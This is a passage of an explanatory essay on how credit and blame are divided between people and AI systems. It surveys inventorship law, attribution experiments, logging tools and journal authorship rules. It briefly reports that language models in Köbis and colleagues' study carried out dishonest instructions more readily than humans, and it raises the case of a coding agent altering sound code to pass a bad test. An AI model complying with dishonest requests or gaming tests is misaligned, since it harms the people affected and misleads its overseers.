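Listing inventors incorrectly can invalidate a patent. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court invalidated patents on railings because the company had left out a Chinese inventor and could not correct the error. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Who Invented That?* that if an AI system conceived the whole invention, there would be no lawful inventor to add. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes AI-assisted projects whose development records show plenty of human activity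 but not which person conceived the invention.

### What the rules reward

India and the United States reached different decisions about *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* because Indian law rewards whoever sets a creative process in motion, while US law rewards only human expression. The decisions did not rest on different findings about how much Thaler contributed. Similarly, the UK government doubts its own rule because it is unsure whether the protection encourages anyone to create, not because of how much computers contribute.

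In 2024, the Patent Office explained that patents exist to reward human ingenuity, but that AI systems might do work that would make a person an inventor if a person did it. A patent that names only Ruth is therefore good evidence that she was the only person the law could reward, but it doesn't show how much of the transaxle came from the AI system.

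## How people assign credit and blame in experiments

Copyright and patent offices can credit only people, but participants in an experiment can give an AI system as much credit or blame as they like. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether people judge an AI system as they would a colleague who did the same work, and whether they judge a person differently for using AI.

### Credit for an AI co-writer

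He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. The participants imagined writing something at work with a partner, either an AI system (77 participants) or a colleague (78). They decided how to credit the partner for various contributions. A score of −3 means the participant is the sole author, 0 means equal authorship, and +3 means the partner is the sole author.

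| Partner's contribution | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revises tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Elaborates on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns the participant's notes into cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes everything on request | 1.85 | 2.47 |
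| Writes everything without a request | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI system usually got less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. For writing a few paragraphs, participants treated a colleague as roughly an equal author but the AI system as a secondary one. The differences for new ideas, cohesive text and unrequested writing were small enough to be due to chance.

We shouldn't read much into small gaps between scores, because a gap of 0.2 could come from the wording or context of the question. The survey asked twice, in almost the same words, about a partner who writes the whole text on request. The AI system scored 1.85 one time and 2.05 the other, and the colleague scored 2.47 and 2.70.

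Some participants gave the AI system less credit because a person had to choose the model, write the prompts and decide whether to publish. Others mentioned the effort people put into writing, but nobody mentioned effort by the AI system. Participants also gave the system more credit when it wrote a whole text unprompted than when it wrote one on request, but this made no clear difference to the credit they gave colleagues. The user's share of the credit seems to depend partly on whether the user started the work.

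The billing engineer started the work but asked for a complete module. A score of 1.85 on this scale is closest to the point where the partner is the main author and the participant gets only an acknowledgement. People might judge code differently, because the survey covered only academic, professional and technical writing. Nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs, so they may not represent the wider public.

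Another limitation of the scale is that more credit for the partner always meant less for the participant, so nobody could answer that neither deserved much.

### Credit and blame for the same quick check

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked people to rate only the user, to test the argument that using AI makes it harder to earn credit but no easier to avoid blame. Their 1,802 participants in four countries read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin writes the post without AI, gets it from a standard language model, or gets it from a model personalised by fine-tuning on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out either to help many people or to spread harmful disinformation.

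Each participant read one version and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences in points between versions, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard |
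|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | No data | +17.6* | No data | +3.7 |

Robin received 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for writing with a standard model than for writing without AI. With a personalised model, the difference was not statistically significant in any country, but there may still have been a loss, since Robin received 4 to 7 fewer points in all three countries with data. Participants who explained their ratings often said that the personalised model drew on Robin's own work and ideas.

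AI use did not significantly reduce blame anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin more for using it. Earp and colleagues don't know why. The extra blame for the personalised model in China was no longer significant after they controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

Participants in every country also rated Robin's blame for the harmful post higher than Robin's credit for the helpful one. They did so even when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. But blame and credit ratings measure different things, so 60 points of blame aren't necessarily more than 50 points of credit. Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit but not Robin's blame, which is better evidence of an asymmetry.

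Robin took the same brief look at the post in every version, much as the billing engineer did with the code, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people judge users who check carefully. A programming error showed Singapore's no-AI group information about language models, so Earp and colleagues discarded that group. They also excluded 150 of the 640 British participants for failing a comprehension check, though the engineer's managers or a jury might include people who would have failed it too.

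### Signing a text that someone else wrote

People don't always credit whoever they privately think wrote a text. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people in July 2022 to post four postcards on a website about an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one of these, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the last as written.

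Participants tended to say that the AI-generated cards should belong to the AI. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on each type of card. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the "AI ghostwriter effect".

They ran a larger study that December, giving 96 people one card supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter named Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a list that included the AI and Sasha, and the results were very different. Of the 96 participants, 71 named the AI as an author.

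Offering the AI as an option probably encouraged people to name it, but the studies differed in other ways. Nobody in the second study could edit the text, and everyone also handled a card supposedly written by a person, which may have made them think harder about credit. The result still suggests that a firm would learn more about who wrote its code from a form with a box for AI-generated work than from a blank field.

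Seventy-nine people named Sasha, the human ghostwriter, eight more than named the AI. Draxler and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant, but their test statistic of 31.92 doesn't fit the counts. With a difference of eight people, the test they describe can't give a value above 8, so the difference might be due to chance.

Many participants who left the AI out regarded it as a tool, like a word processor. Others said naming it was a matter of honesty towards the reader. A postcard is a weak test of how people would act at work, because a signature on one mostly identifies the sender, whereas a name on a report or a piece of code can affect somebody's pay.

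### Blame in mixed teams

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of either a person and an AI system or two people. An internal investigation found that the team had made a serious mistake, but participants weren't told which member was at fault.

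Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. In some versions they imagined being the first member, and in others they judged another employee. The figures below are the responsibility they gave that person, out of 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Teammate is AI | Teammate is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Self | 47.81 | 40.81 |
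| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.59 | 51.42 |
| 2 | 602 | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that customers couldn't repay | Self | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.10 | 55.08 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Self | 55.64 | 45.30 |

The paper also gives the first figure for falsified information as 65.59, but its overall result for that experiment fits 64.59.

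Working with an AI system raised the person's share by 7 points in the first experiment and by 9 to 13 points in the others. People still judged themselves more leniently. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves about 8 points less than another employee in the same mixed team. In the first, they gave themselves slightly less than half even when their teammate was an AI system.

Participants also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. When both team members were human, most participants split responsibility fairly evenly, but answers varied much more when one member was an AI system. In the case of the falsified information, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 22.68 for mixed teams and 10.79 for human ones. Some participants evidently put most of the responsibility on the AI system, though more of them leaned toward the human.

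Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI system as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose how to act. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as considerably more autonomous than the AI system. Differences in these ratings accounted statistically for 5.33 of the 12.15 points by which having an AI teammate raised the person's responsibility.

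This is suggestive, but the experiment didn't vary how much freedom the AI system had. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the human as more autonomous to justify the blame they had assigned. Researchers could test this better by telling some participants that the AI system could approve loans by itself, and others that it could only make recommendations.

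Two other explanations did worse than autonomy. Working with an AI system didn't make participants feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They thought it had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't explain how they assigned responsibility. The comparison with autonomy isn't quite fair, however, because similar questions tend to produce similar answers, and participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider between the two team members. They rated mind on a separate seven-point scale, and only for the teammate.

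Nyilasy and colleagues' claim that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split is debatable. Banks often expect employees to check an AI system's recommendations, so a participant who assumed that this bank did would have had a reason to blame the employee more. The experiments also took place in a single setting, and the researchers did not preregister them, meaning that they didn't publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

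### When an AI system shares the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, either of whom could be a person or a machine, and participants could trace each mistake to one of them. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

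In both sets of experiments, people tended to blame the human when the machine wasn't clearly the only one at fault. Awad and colleagues add that people do blame a machine that was clearly the only one to make a mistake. Both the agent and the engineer made mistakes in the billing story, so most people would probably blame the engineer more. In the version where the engineer tested the module carefully, they would probably put more of the blame on the agent.

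Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared car warning systems that used AI with purely mechanical ones. Participants gave some of the responsibility to the AI system, even though it only advised the driver, but none to the mechanical one.

The results are compatible because Longin and colleagues compared an AI system with an ordinary device, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared one with a human colleague. Together, they suggest that people give an AI system more responsibility than a simple tool but less than a person in the same job. The engineer's share of the blame could therefore fall if an agent replaced the calculator, and rise if it replaced a human programmer.

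These findings are harder to reconcile with the 2021 study of bail decisions, in which participants blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree. The way researchers ask about responsibility may affect the answers. On the slider used by Nyilasy and colleagues, anyone who thought that an AI system couldn't really be responsible had to move responsibility to the human. If the human had been rated on a separate scale, the same participant might not have given the human any more blame.

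### Looser instructions and more cheating

In these studies, people judge work after it is finished. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead studied how people behave when they delegate to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants did a die-rolling task that paid more for higher reported numbers, so they could earn more by cheating. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

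| Who reports the rolls | What the participant specifies | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report | About 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Which examples to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | A balance between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

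Participants who cheated by giving the machine rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a one. Those who set a goal only had to favour profit and could leave the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this distance from the lie makes cheating easier for people to accept.

Vagueness may not be the only reason participants cheated. The goal setting also offered them profit as an option, which may have suggested cheating to people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of it. A vague instruction that doesn't mention money might lead to less cheating.

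Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either language models or other people. Participants didn't always request more cheating from the models than from humans, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human assistant might have refused, so a person who delegates to a model may lose a check on their own conduct.

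The die-rolling task measures how people behave when real money is at stake, but it doesn't show whom observers would blame. It does give observers a reason to ask why an instruction was vague. The billing engineer overlooked rounding. An engineer who told the agent to "maximise revenue", hoping it would round charges up, would have given an equally vague instruction for a much worse reason.

### How closely people follow a formal score

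Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), predicts how responsible each party should seem. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) tested it on 40 people recruited online. Participants rated how responsible one player was for a team's result in an imaginary game show, where each player had to click a dot on a screen a certain number of times. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules.

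When the team's rules stayed the same, the ratings followed the score closely. The average rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change for the player to become decisive, 58 when only one would, and 82 or 90 when the player was already decisive.

The score matched participants' judgments much less well when the rules varied. Suppose both members of a two-person team fail. If one success would have been enough, either player could have saved the team, so each scores 1. If the team needed both to succeed, neither could have saved it alone, so each scores 1/2. Participants instead held a player more responsible when the team needed both to succeed.

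Lagnado and colleagues explain this by how critical a player seems before the game begins. A player the team can't do without is fully critical, while two players who can replace each other are each half as critical. The formal score alone correlated at 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A weighted combination of the score and criticality reached 0.90, although adding an adjustable weight usually improves a model's fit.

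The two versions of the billing story resemble these two-person teams. In the original, either party alone could have prevented the overcharging, but in the variant with two settings, preventing it would have taken both. If people judged the billing story as they judged the game, they would hold the engineer more responsible in the variant, even though the engineer's score is only half as high there.

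They might not, because every player in the game had the same task, whereas the engineer's review was supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. People may see a reviewer as critical even when a better rule would have made the review unnecessary. The players were also all human, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would apply the same reasoning to an AI agent.

The research also suggests that people don't always divide a fixed amount of blame among those who failed. Lagnado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a team that needed players C and D to succeed, along with either A or B. When A and two others failed, people blamed A less if the player who succeeded was B rather than C. Dividing the blame equally among the three who failed would have given A the same share in both cases. People apparently considered how much A's failure mattered to the result.

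### What imagined cases leave out

Most of these experiments give participants the facts that people in a real dispute would argue about. Earp and colleagues' participants knew how Robin had produced the post and how briefly Robin had checked it. The engineer's colleagues might not know whether the engineer or the agent had suggested part of the module, and the engineer might not remember either. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember whether they created something with AI or without it.

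*Who Shaped What?* (2026) avoids some of this artificiality by asking people about images they had edited themselves, using a tool that linked each step by the person or the AI to the part of the image it affected. The paper concludes from earlier research that people don't judge creative contributions only by how much the person or the AI did. An engineer might therefore get a lot of credit for a single correction that saves the module.

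Participants also face no consequences for their answers about imagined cases. Someone can use a slider to accept 48 points of responsibility for discriminatory lending without risking a job. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether people would report an error, apologise or accept a penalty. People might defend themselves much harder at a disciplinary hearing.

Participants answering the same question about "an AI system" can also have very different systems in mind. Someone who pictures a program that only calculates credit scores may put most of the responsibility on the loan officer, while someone who pictures an agent that approves loans overnight may not.

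### Why common judgements do not settle what people deserve

Even a perfectly realistic experiment would show only what people think someone deserves, and their answers can depend on things that don't affect what that person or system actually deserves. For example, an AI system's contribution to a postcard doesn't grow because a website lists AI as a possible author, and Robin isn't more careless for using a language model in Britain instead of the United States.

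Even widespread agreement about credit or blame can be based on a shared mistake. If people blame loan officers because they assume that humans can overrule the AI system, they will be unfair to an officer whose bank forbids it.

The experiments can still help a firm predict whether its engineers will see a bonus scheme as fair, or help a defence lawyer anticipate how a jury might react. They also matter to philosophers who argue from reactions to invented cases, because a philosopher who calls a verdict obvious should be troubled if most people reject it.

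Participants' reasons can be more helpful than their ratings, because we can check the reasons against the facts. Some participants gave Robin little credit because they thought Robin had put in little effort. If colleagues deny the engineer credit for the same reason, but the engineer spent a week testing the module, then the engineer deserves credit by the colleagues' own standard.

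## What logs and memory reveal about who contributed what

Colleagues can find out whether the engineer spent a week testing the module only if somebody remembers it or kept a record. Every other way of dividing credit and blame needs similar facts. We need to know who switched on which setting to build a causal model of the overcharging, and the firm needs to know which lines a person wrote to register the code. People usually work with AI systems in writing, so there is often a log, but long logs are hard to interpret and may omit the choices that mattered.

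### Tracing requirements through a conversation

A finished text can be a poor guide to who shaped it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine a student who types every word of an essay after an AI system has proposed its thesis. Another student dictates every goal and constraint and uses the AI system as a typist. To tell such cases apart, they built CoTrace, which analyses the conversation instead of the finished work. It uses language models to do this in four steps:

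1. Identify the goal and the actions. CoTrace works out what the participants are trying to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. It splits each message into single actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. Split the goal into requirements. These are the smallest conditions that someone could check with a yes or no, such as including a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace links each requirement to the turn that introduced it and tracks later changes.
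3. Look for influence. If the user asks for a rest stop, that is a direct influence on the requirement. If the chatbot had first proposed a tiring afternoon, which prompted the user to ask, that is an indirect influence.
4. Add up the scores. A direct influence scores 4 or 5 and an indirect one scores 1 to 3. CoTrace totals each party's scores, keeping goal-shaping separate from execution.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 publicly available conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, models made 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals and 96–99% of that to carrying them out. Models rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to the detailed requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did.

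A contributor may shape only a small part of the goal, but that part can still include the choice that causes the trouble. The engineer's goal of having a billing module was fine, but one detail caused customers to overpay.

### Why agents scored lower than chatbots

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot conversations with logs of people working with AI agents. The agents introduced a much smaller share of the requirements:

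| Task | Chatbots' share | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

They think this suggests agents show less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody stated or adopted in the conversation, and leaves out implementation methods and one-off decisions. So an agent could make many choices without mentioning them and still get a low score.

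A simulation gives this explanation some support. A second AI model played the user in 288 runs. Assistants contributed directly to 43% of the requirements when they had to send a message before each action, but only 25% when they could act without one. Having to send messages may also have led them to propose more, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from choices they would otherwise have made silently.

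CoTrace would probably miss the rounding rule, the most important choice in the billing story. The agent wrote the rule into the code without discussing it, so the conversation contains no requirement about rounding. The engineer, who gave the only instruction, would get nearly all the credit for shaping the module.

In another simulation, vague instructions increased the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. This is a rise of 39 percentage points, but the reported increases were 32 points in the chat setting and 18 in the agent setting, and it is unclear how these produce the overall figure. Both increases still suggest that the AI system supplies more of the requirements when the user specifies less.

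### What the scores can't measure

The results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2, which Kim and colleagues mainly used, traced 37% of requirements to the AI assistant, while a much smaller Llama model traced 77%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results were closer to GPT-5.2's, but the links the two models made between actions and requirements overlapped by only about 70%.

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's findings by hand and judged 92–97% of them correct. The check covered only what CoTrace had found, so it can't show how many requirements CoTrace missed. In six of the nine errors about influence, CoTrace credited the wrong party. Sometimes it gave the main credit to a user who had set a broad goal when the model had worked out the specific requirement, which is the worst mistake it could make in cases of partial direction.

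The conversations also involved older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much less capable than the agents available in late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people and agents divide work now.

Even with a perfect judge, the scores would not measure the value of anyone's work. CoTrace adds up the scores of separate actions, so a user who spreads a request over three messages could score higher than one who makes it in a single message. Kim and colleagues warn against treating the scores as measures of responsibility or quality. In their simulations, the number of requirements barely correlated with the quality of the result. The scores also don't measure what the user would have achieved without the model, so a firm couldn't use them as coalition values.

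### How people reacted to seeing the analysis

Ten people each planned a day out for visiting parents with a chatbot. They rated their own and the chatbot's contributions on a five-point scale, looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, and rated them again. On average, they lowered their rating of their own contribution to carrying out the plan by 1.8 points and raised the chatbot's by 0.5. Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

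Their ratings of who shaped the goals changed less consistently. People changed the chatbot's rating by an average of 1.6 points, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average rating fell by only 0.4. The analysis evidently changed people's minds, but it didn't generally persuade them that the chatbot had shaped more of the plan than they had thought. The study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed participants.

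One participant complained that CoTrace gave them no credit for execution, although they had used the chatbot's plan as a list of options and picked the ones they wanted. CoTrace had missed "the cognitive work of choosing". Most logs miss this work too. They record all of an agent's messages and commands, but if a person spends an hour comparing options and then types "yes", the log may show only that word.

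Kim and colleagues also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used a chatbot for an assignment. Both submissions had originally scored 100. After using CoTrace, the reviewers revised their estimates of how much the students had relied on the chatbot in three of four cases, but they didn't change any grades. One reviewer gave the first student 0 both before and after, while the other gave the same student 100, even though they had seen the same log and broadly agreed about how the student had used the chatbot.

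### What people remember a week later

Without a log, people have to rely on source memory, the ability to recall where an idea or sentence came from. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas about each. Participants used a chatbot for half the problems. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time.

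About a week later, participants saw their sentences mixed with others they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or with AI support. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
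| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

Participants did worst when the chatbot supplied an idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They usually claimed the idea as their own, which made them less accurate than random guessing. They saw only the sentence again, not the chatbot's idea, so remembering that they had written the sentence may have misled them.

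They were also too confident. In that situation, their average confidence about the idea was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Over the whole test, they overestimated their accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

These results cast doubt on disclosure forms that people fill in afterwards. Some journals, for example, may require authors to declare AI use in manuscripts they drafted before the rule existed. An honest author could easily claim an idea that came from a chatbot. People also make the opposite mistake: when the chatbot wrote up a participant's own idea, the participant credited the idea to AI about a third of the time.

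Memory errors matter more for inventorship than for the US Copyright Office's disclaimer. The disclaimer concerns expression, and people remembered fairly well who wrote a sentence. Inventorship depends on who conceived an idea, which they remembered much less reliably.

People may do better outside the experiment. Participants couldn't look at their chat histories, didn't expect a memory test, and had no particular stake in the problems. Someone who has worked on an invention for months might remember its origins more clearly. The experiment also didn't test programming. But looking up a chat history means relying on a log again, and filling in the form on the same day would be an easy precaution.

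### Whether the information ever existed

Imteyaz and colleagues think that better logs would often fail too, because the information people want was never produced, a problem they call "contribution dissolution". They argue that colleagues ordinarily learn who contributed what by seeing someone propose an idea, objecting to it, and hearing that person defend it. If the person develops the idea with an agent instead, no colleague sees this happen. The idea may also take shape only as the person responds to the agent's text, so there was never a clear boundary between the two contributions to record.

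They designed a workshop exercise to demonstrate the problem. Groups receive a final report, several drafts, and a log of every interaction with an agent. They have 30 minutes to answer four questions:

- Who had the original idea for the report's central framing?
- Whose position won when two collaborators disagreed?
- Which contributions survived the agent's rewriting, and which didn't?
- Who is accountable if the central claim turns out to be wrong?

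Imteyaz and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that the log will provide no definitive answers. The organisers write the materials themselves, so they decide how hard the questions are.

The questions are also hard for different reasons. With complete drafts, a group should often be able to work out which contributions survived. If the collaborators disagreed in writing, it should also be able to see whose position won. It could find where the central framing first appeared in writing, but not whether somebody had suggested it over lunch, because nobody recorded that conversation. The last question is about duties, so the answer wouldn't be in a log of interactions even if every contribution were clear.

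The argument is more convincing for ideas that neither party would have had alone. Suppose the engineer asks a vague question, the agent gives a clumsy answer, and the answer makes the engineer think of a better design. Both were necessary, and if Sartorio is right that causal contribution has no degrees, there is no fact about who contributed more. But we can still establish what each did. Two people at a whiteboard also come up with ideas this way, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

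When an engineer works with an agent instead of a colleague, there may be no one who can say later whether the engineer understood the design and could defend it. A chat log records the words more exactly than any colleague could remember them, but it may contain little evidence of understanding. A firm could get some of that evidence by asking the engineer to explain the design now, although a good explanation might reflect what the engineer learned after the work was done.

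Imteyaz and colleagues accept that records work well when the contributions remain separable, as when an agent only checks grammar.

### Records made during the work

Several tools are designed to record more than a chat log does. One of these, DraftMarks (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026), tracks a writer's keystrokes and displays the history inside the finished text. Readers see masking tape over AI-generated passages and can click on eraser crumbs to reveal the writer's prompts.

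Siddiqui and colleagues tested DraftMarks on 70 people whose jobs involved writing. All read the same essay, which a person had written with ChatGPT. Half used DraftMarks, while the others saw the AI-generated sentences highlighted beside the chat log. On average, the DraftMarks group answered 4.29 of seven questions correctly, and the other group answered 2.86.

The group with the chat log still felt well informed. When asked whether they had enough information about the writing process, they gave an average rating of 5.24 out of 7, not far below the DraftMarks group's 5.74. A manager who skims an agent's log may also feel sure they understood it.

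DraftMarks can also misattribute text, because it treats text as human if it can match it to keystrokes and as AI-generated if it can't. A writer would therefore get credit for a chatbot's paragraph by retyping it, and lose credit for their own notes by pasting them in from another program. Siddiqui and colleagues also accept that the traces may not show what a writer intended. They added a way for writers to note their reasons but haven't tested it.

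*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a tool that records intentions more directly. Writers place each request to an agent next to the text it concerns, and Reactant saves the request with the exact text before and after the edit. The agent must also declare which old words became which new ones, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent had corrected a word or deleted it and written another.

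In one case, a researcher found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student. The record showed that the passage resulted from an overly vague instruction, which gave the agent only partial direction and also caused it to change another file. But Xiao notes that such a record doesn't establish that the agent understood the request.

The record can also be incomplete. Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it. Of the introduction's 62 recorded versions, 23 came from changes made outside the tool, so the record doesn't show whether someone typed or pasted the new sentences in those versions.

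Recording people's work also has drawbacks. Writers may not want readers to see their hesitation or discarded drafts. *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of creative writing with AI, found that showing which contributions came from AI made people more aware of them but also caused "identity anxiety" and reduced their use of AI. If people avoid useful tools or move their work to unrecorded ones, the firm could end up with worse work and worse records.

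These tools can't recover a boundary that never existed, so they don't refute Imteyaz and colleagues. But they reduce the number of cases in which the information existed and somebody failed to keep it, which probably include many workplace disputes.

### The records that would settle the billing dispute

The firm could answer most factual questions about the module if it had kept the right records:

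| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the engineer ask for? | The instruction and any later messages |
| What other instructions did the agent have? | Everything the agent's software sent to its model |
| Where did the rounding rule come from? | The firm's code at the time, and repeated runs with one detail changed |
| When did the rule enter the module? | Saved versions of the code, with test results |
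| Did the engineer look at it? | The files the engineer opened, the tests they ran and their comments |

The engineer's prompt would not be enough to show who contributed what. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that they send their models instructions and tool descriptions that users didn't write. Developers sometimes revise these instructions in ways that affect coding style and how the agent uses its tools. If the developer had told the agent to avoid asking questions, for example, the developer would bear more responsibility.

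The firm's old code matters because the agent may have copied the rule from it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that coding agents follow existing code over their own defaults, and that a file's location alone can determine which example they follow. A colleague who wrote a bad invoice script years ago might then have contributed to the result. The firm could test this by removing the script and running the agent again several times.

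Saved versions of the finished module may not show why the agent changed a particular line. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that records which failed tests led an agent to revise a piece of code. If the agent had replaced a sound rule to pass a badly written test, this record would show it.

Raising the question before anyone wrote the code would be better still. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that asks programmers about design decisions, stores their answers in a "Decision Bank", and turns each one into tests. In a study of 14 programmers, the tool helped keep programmer and agent in agreement about the design. With such a tool, the billing engineer might have been asked about rounding and chosen the correct rule, which would have prevented the overcharging.

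The engineer's contribution would remain the hardest to reconstruct. If the file was open for 20 seconds, the engineer may have read the rule or looked at something else. A checkpoint requiring the engineer to write down why the rule was acceptable would provide better evidence.

Even if the firm learns that the agent copied an old rule and that the engineer had the file open but never noticed the rule, it would still have to decide whether the engineer should have noticed. Records of other reviews could show how closely the firm's engineers usually read an agent's code, but the usual practice might itself be careless.

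## How credit is given for research done with AI

The list of authors on a research paper is a public record of who deserves credit for the work. Journals don't allow AI systems on that list, whatever the systems contributed.

### Why an AI system can't be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for the submitted work. They also aren't legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society adopts the same statement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, similarly says that chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

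These reasons concern accountability rather than contribution. A model that supplied every idea in a paper would still be ineligible for authorship, because nobody could hold it to account if the paper turned out to be wrong. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to agents that can do research independently. Scientists who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. A scientist who gives an agent a goal and returns to a finished paper may be unable to answer those questions.

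In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that AI systems can't answer for papers but argues that authors don't have to. Ordinary scientific practice offers some support for this. On a paper with fifty authors, the person who ran the DNA sequencer may be unable to defend the statistics, and journals list authors who died before publication. COPE's defenders could reply that somebody on the list can still answer for each part. That supports requiring at least one human author, but it doesn't explain why a model couldn't be listed as well.

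### Signing for ideas that came from a model

Journals and conferences use disclosure to tell readers about AI use that the author list doesn't show. ICMJE wants authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that hiding it may count as misconduct. In January, ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance with a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, in which it asks authors to name the tool and say what they used it for. The International Conference on Learning Representations holds authors responsible for whatever a model produces for them, and rejects papers when authors don't disclose extensive use of one.

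One objection is that these rules make people put their names to ideas they didn't have. Readers usually take a name on a paper to mean that the person helped produce the ideas and will answer for them. If a model produced the main idea, only the second is true. The billing engineer is in the same position, because they approved a rounding rule they never thought about.

A specific disclosure can correct the false impression, but many are too vague. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers report that they developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra" and verified everything themselves. Readers can tell that the researchers vouch for the theorems, but not whether a person or the model had the crucial idea. The vague wording may be accurate, since an idea can come out of a discussion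 without clearly belonging to either side.

### The spanning-tree algorithm

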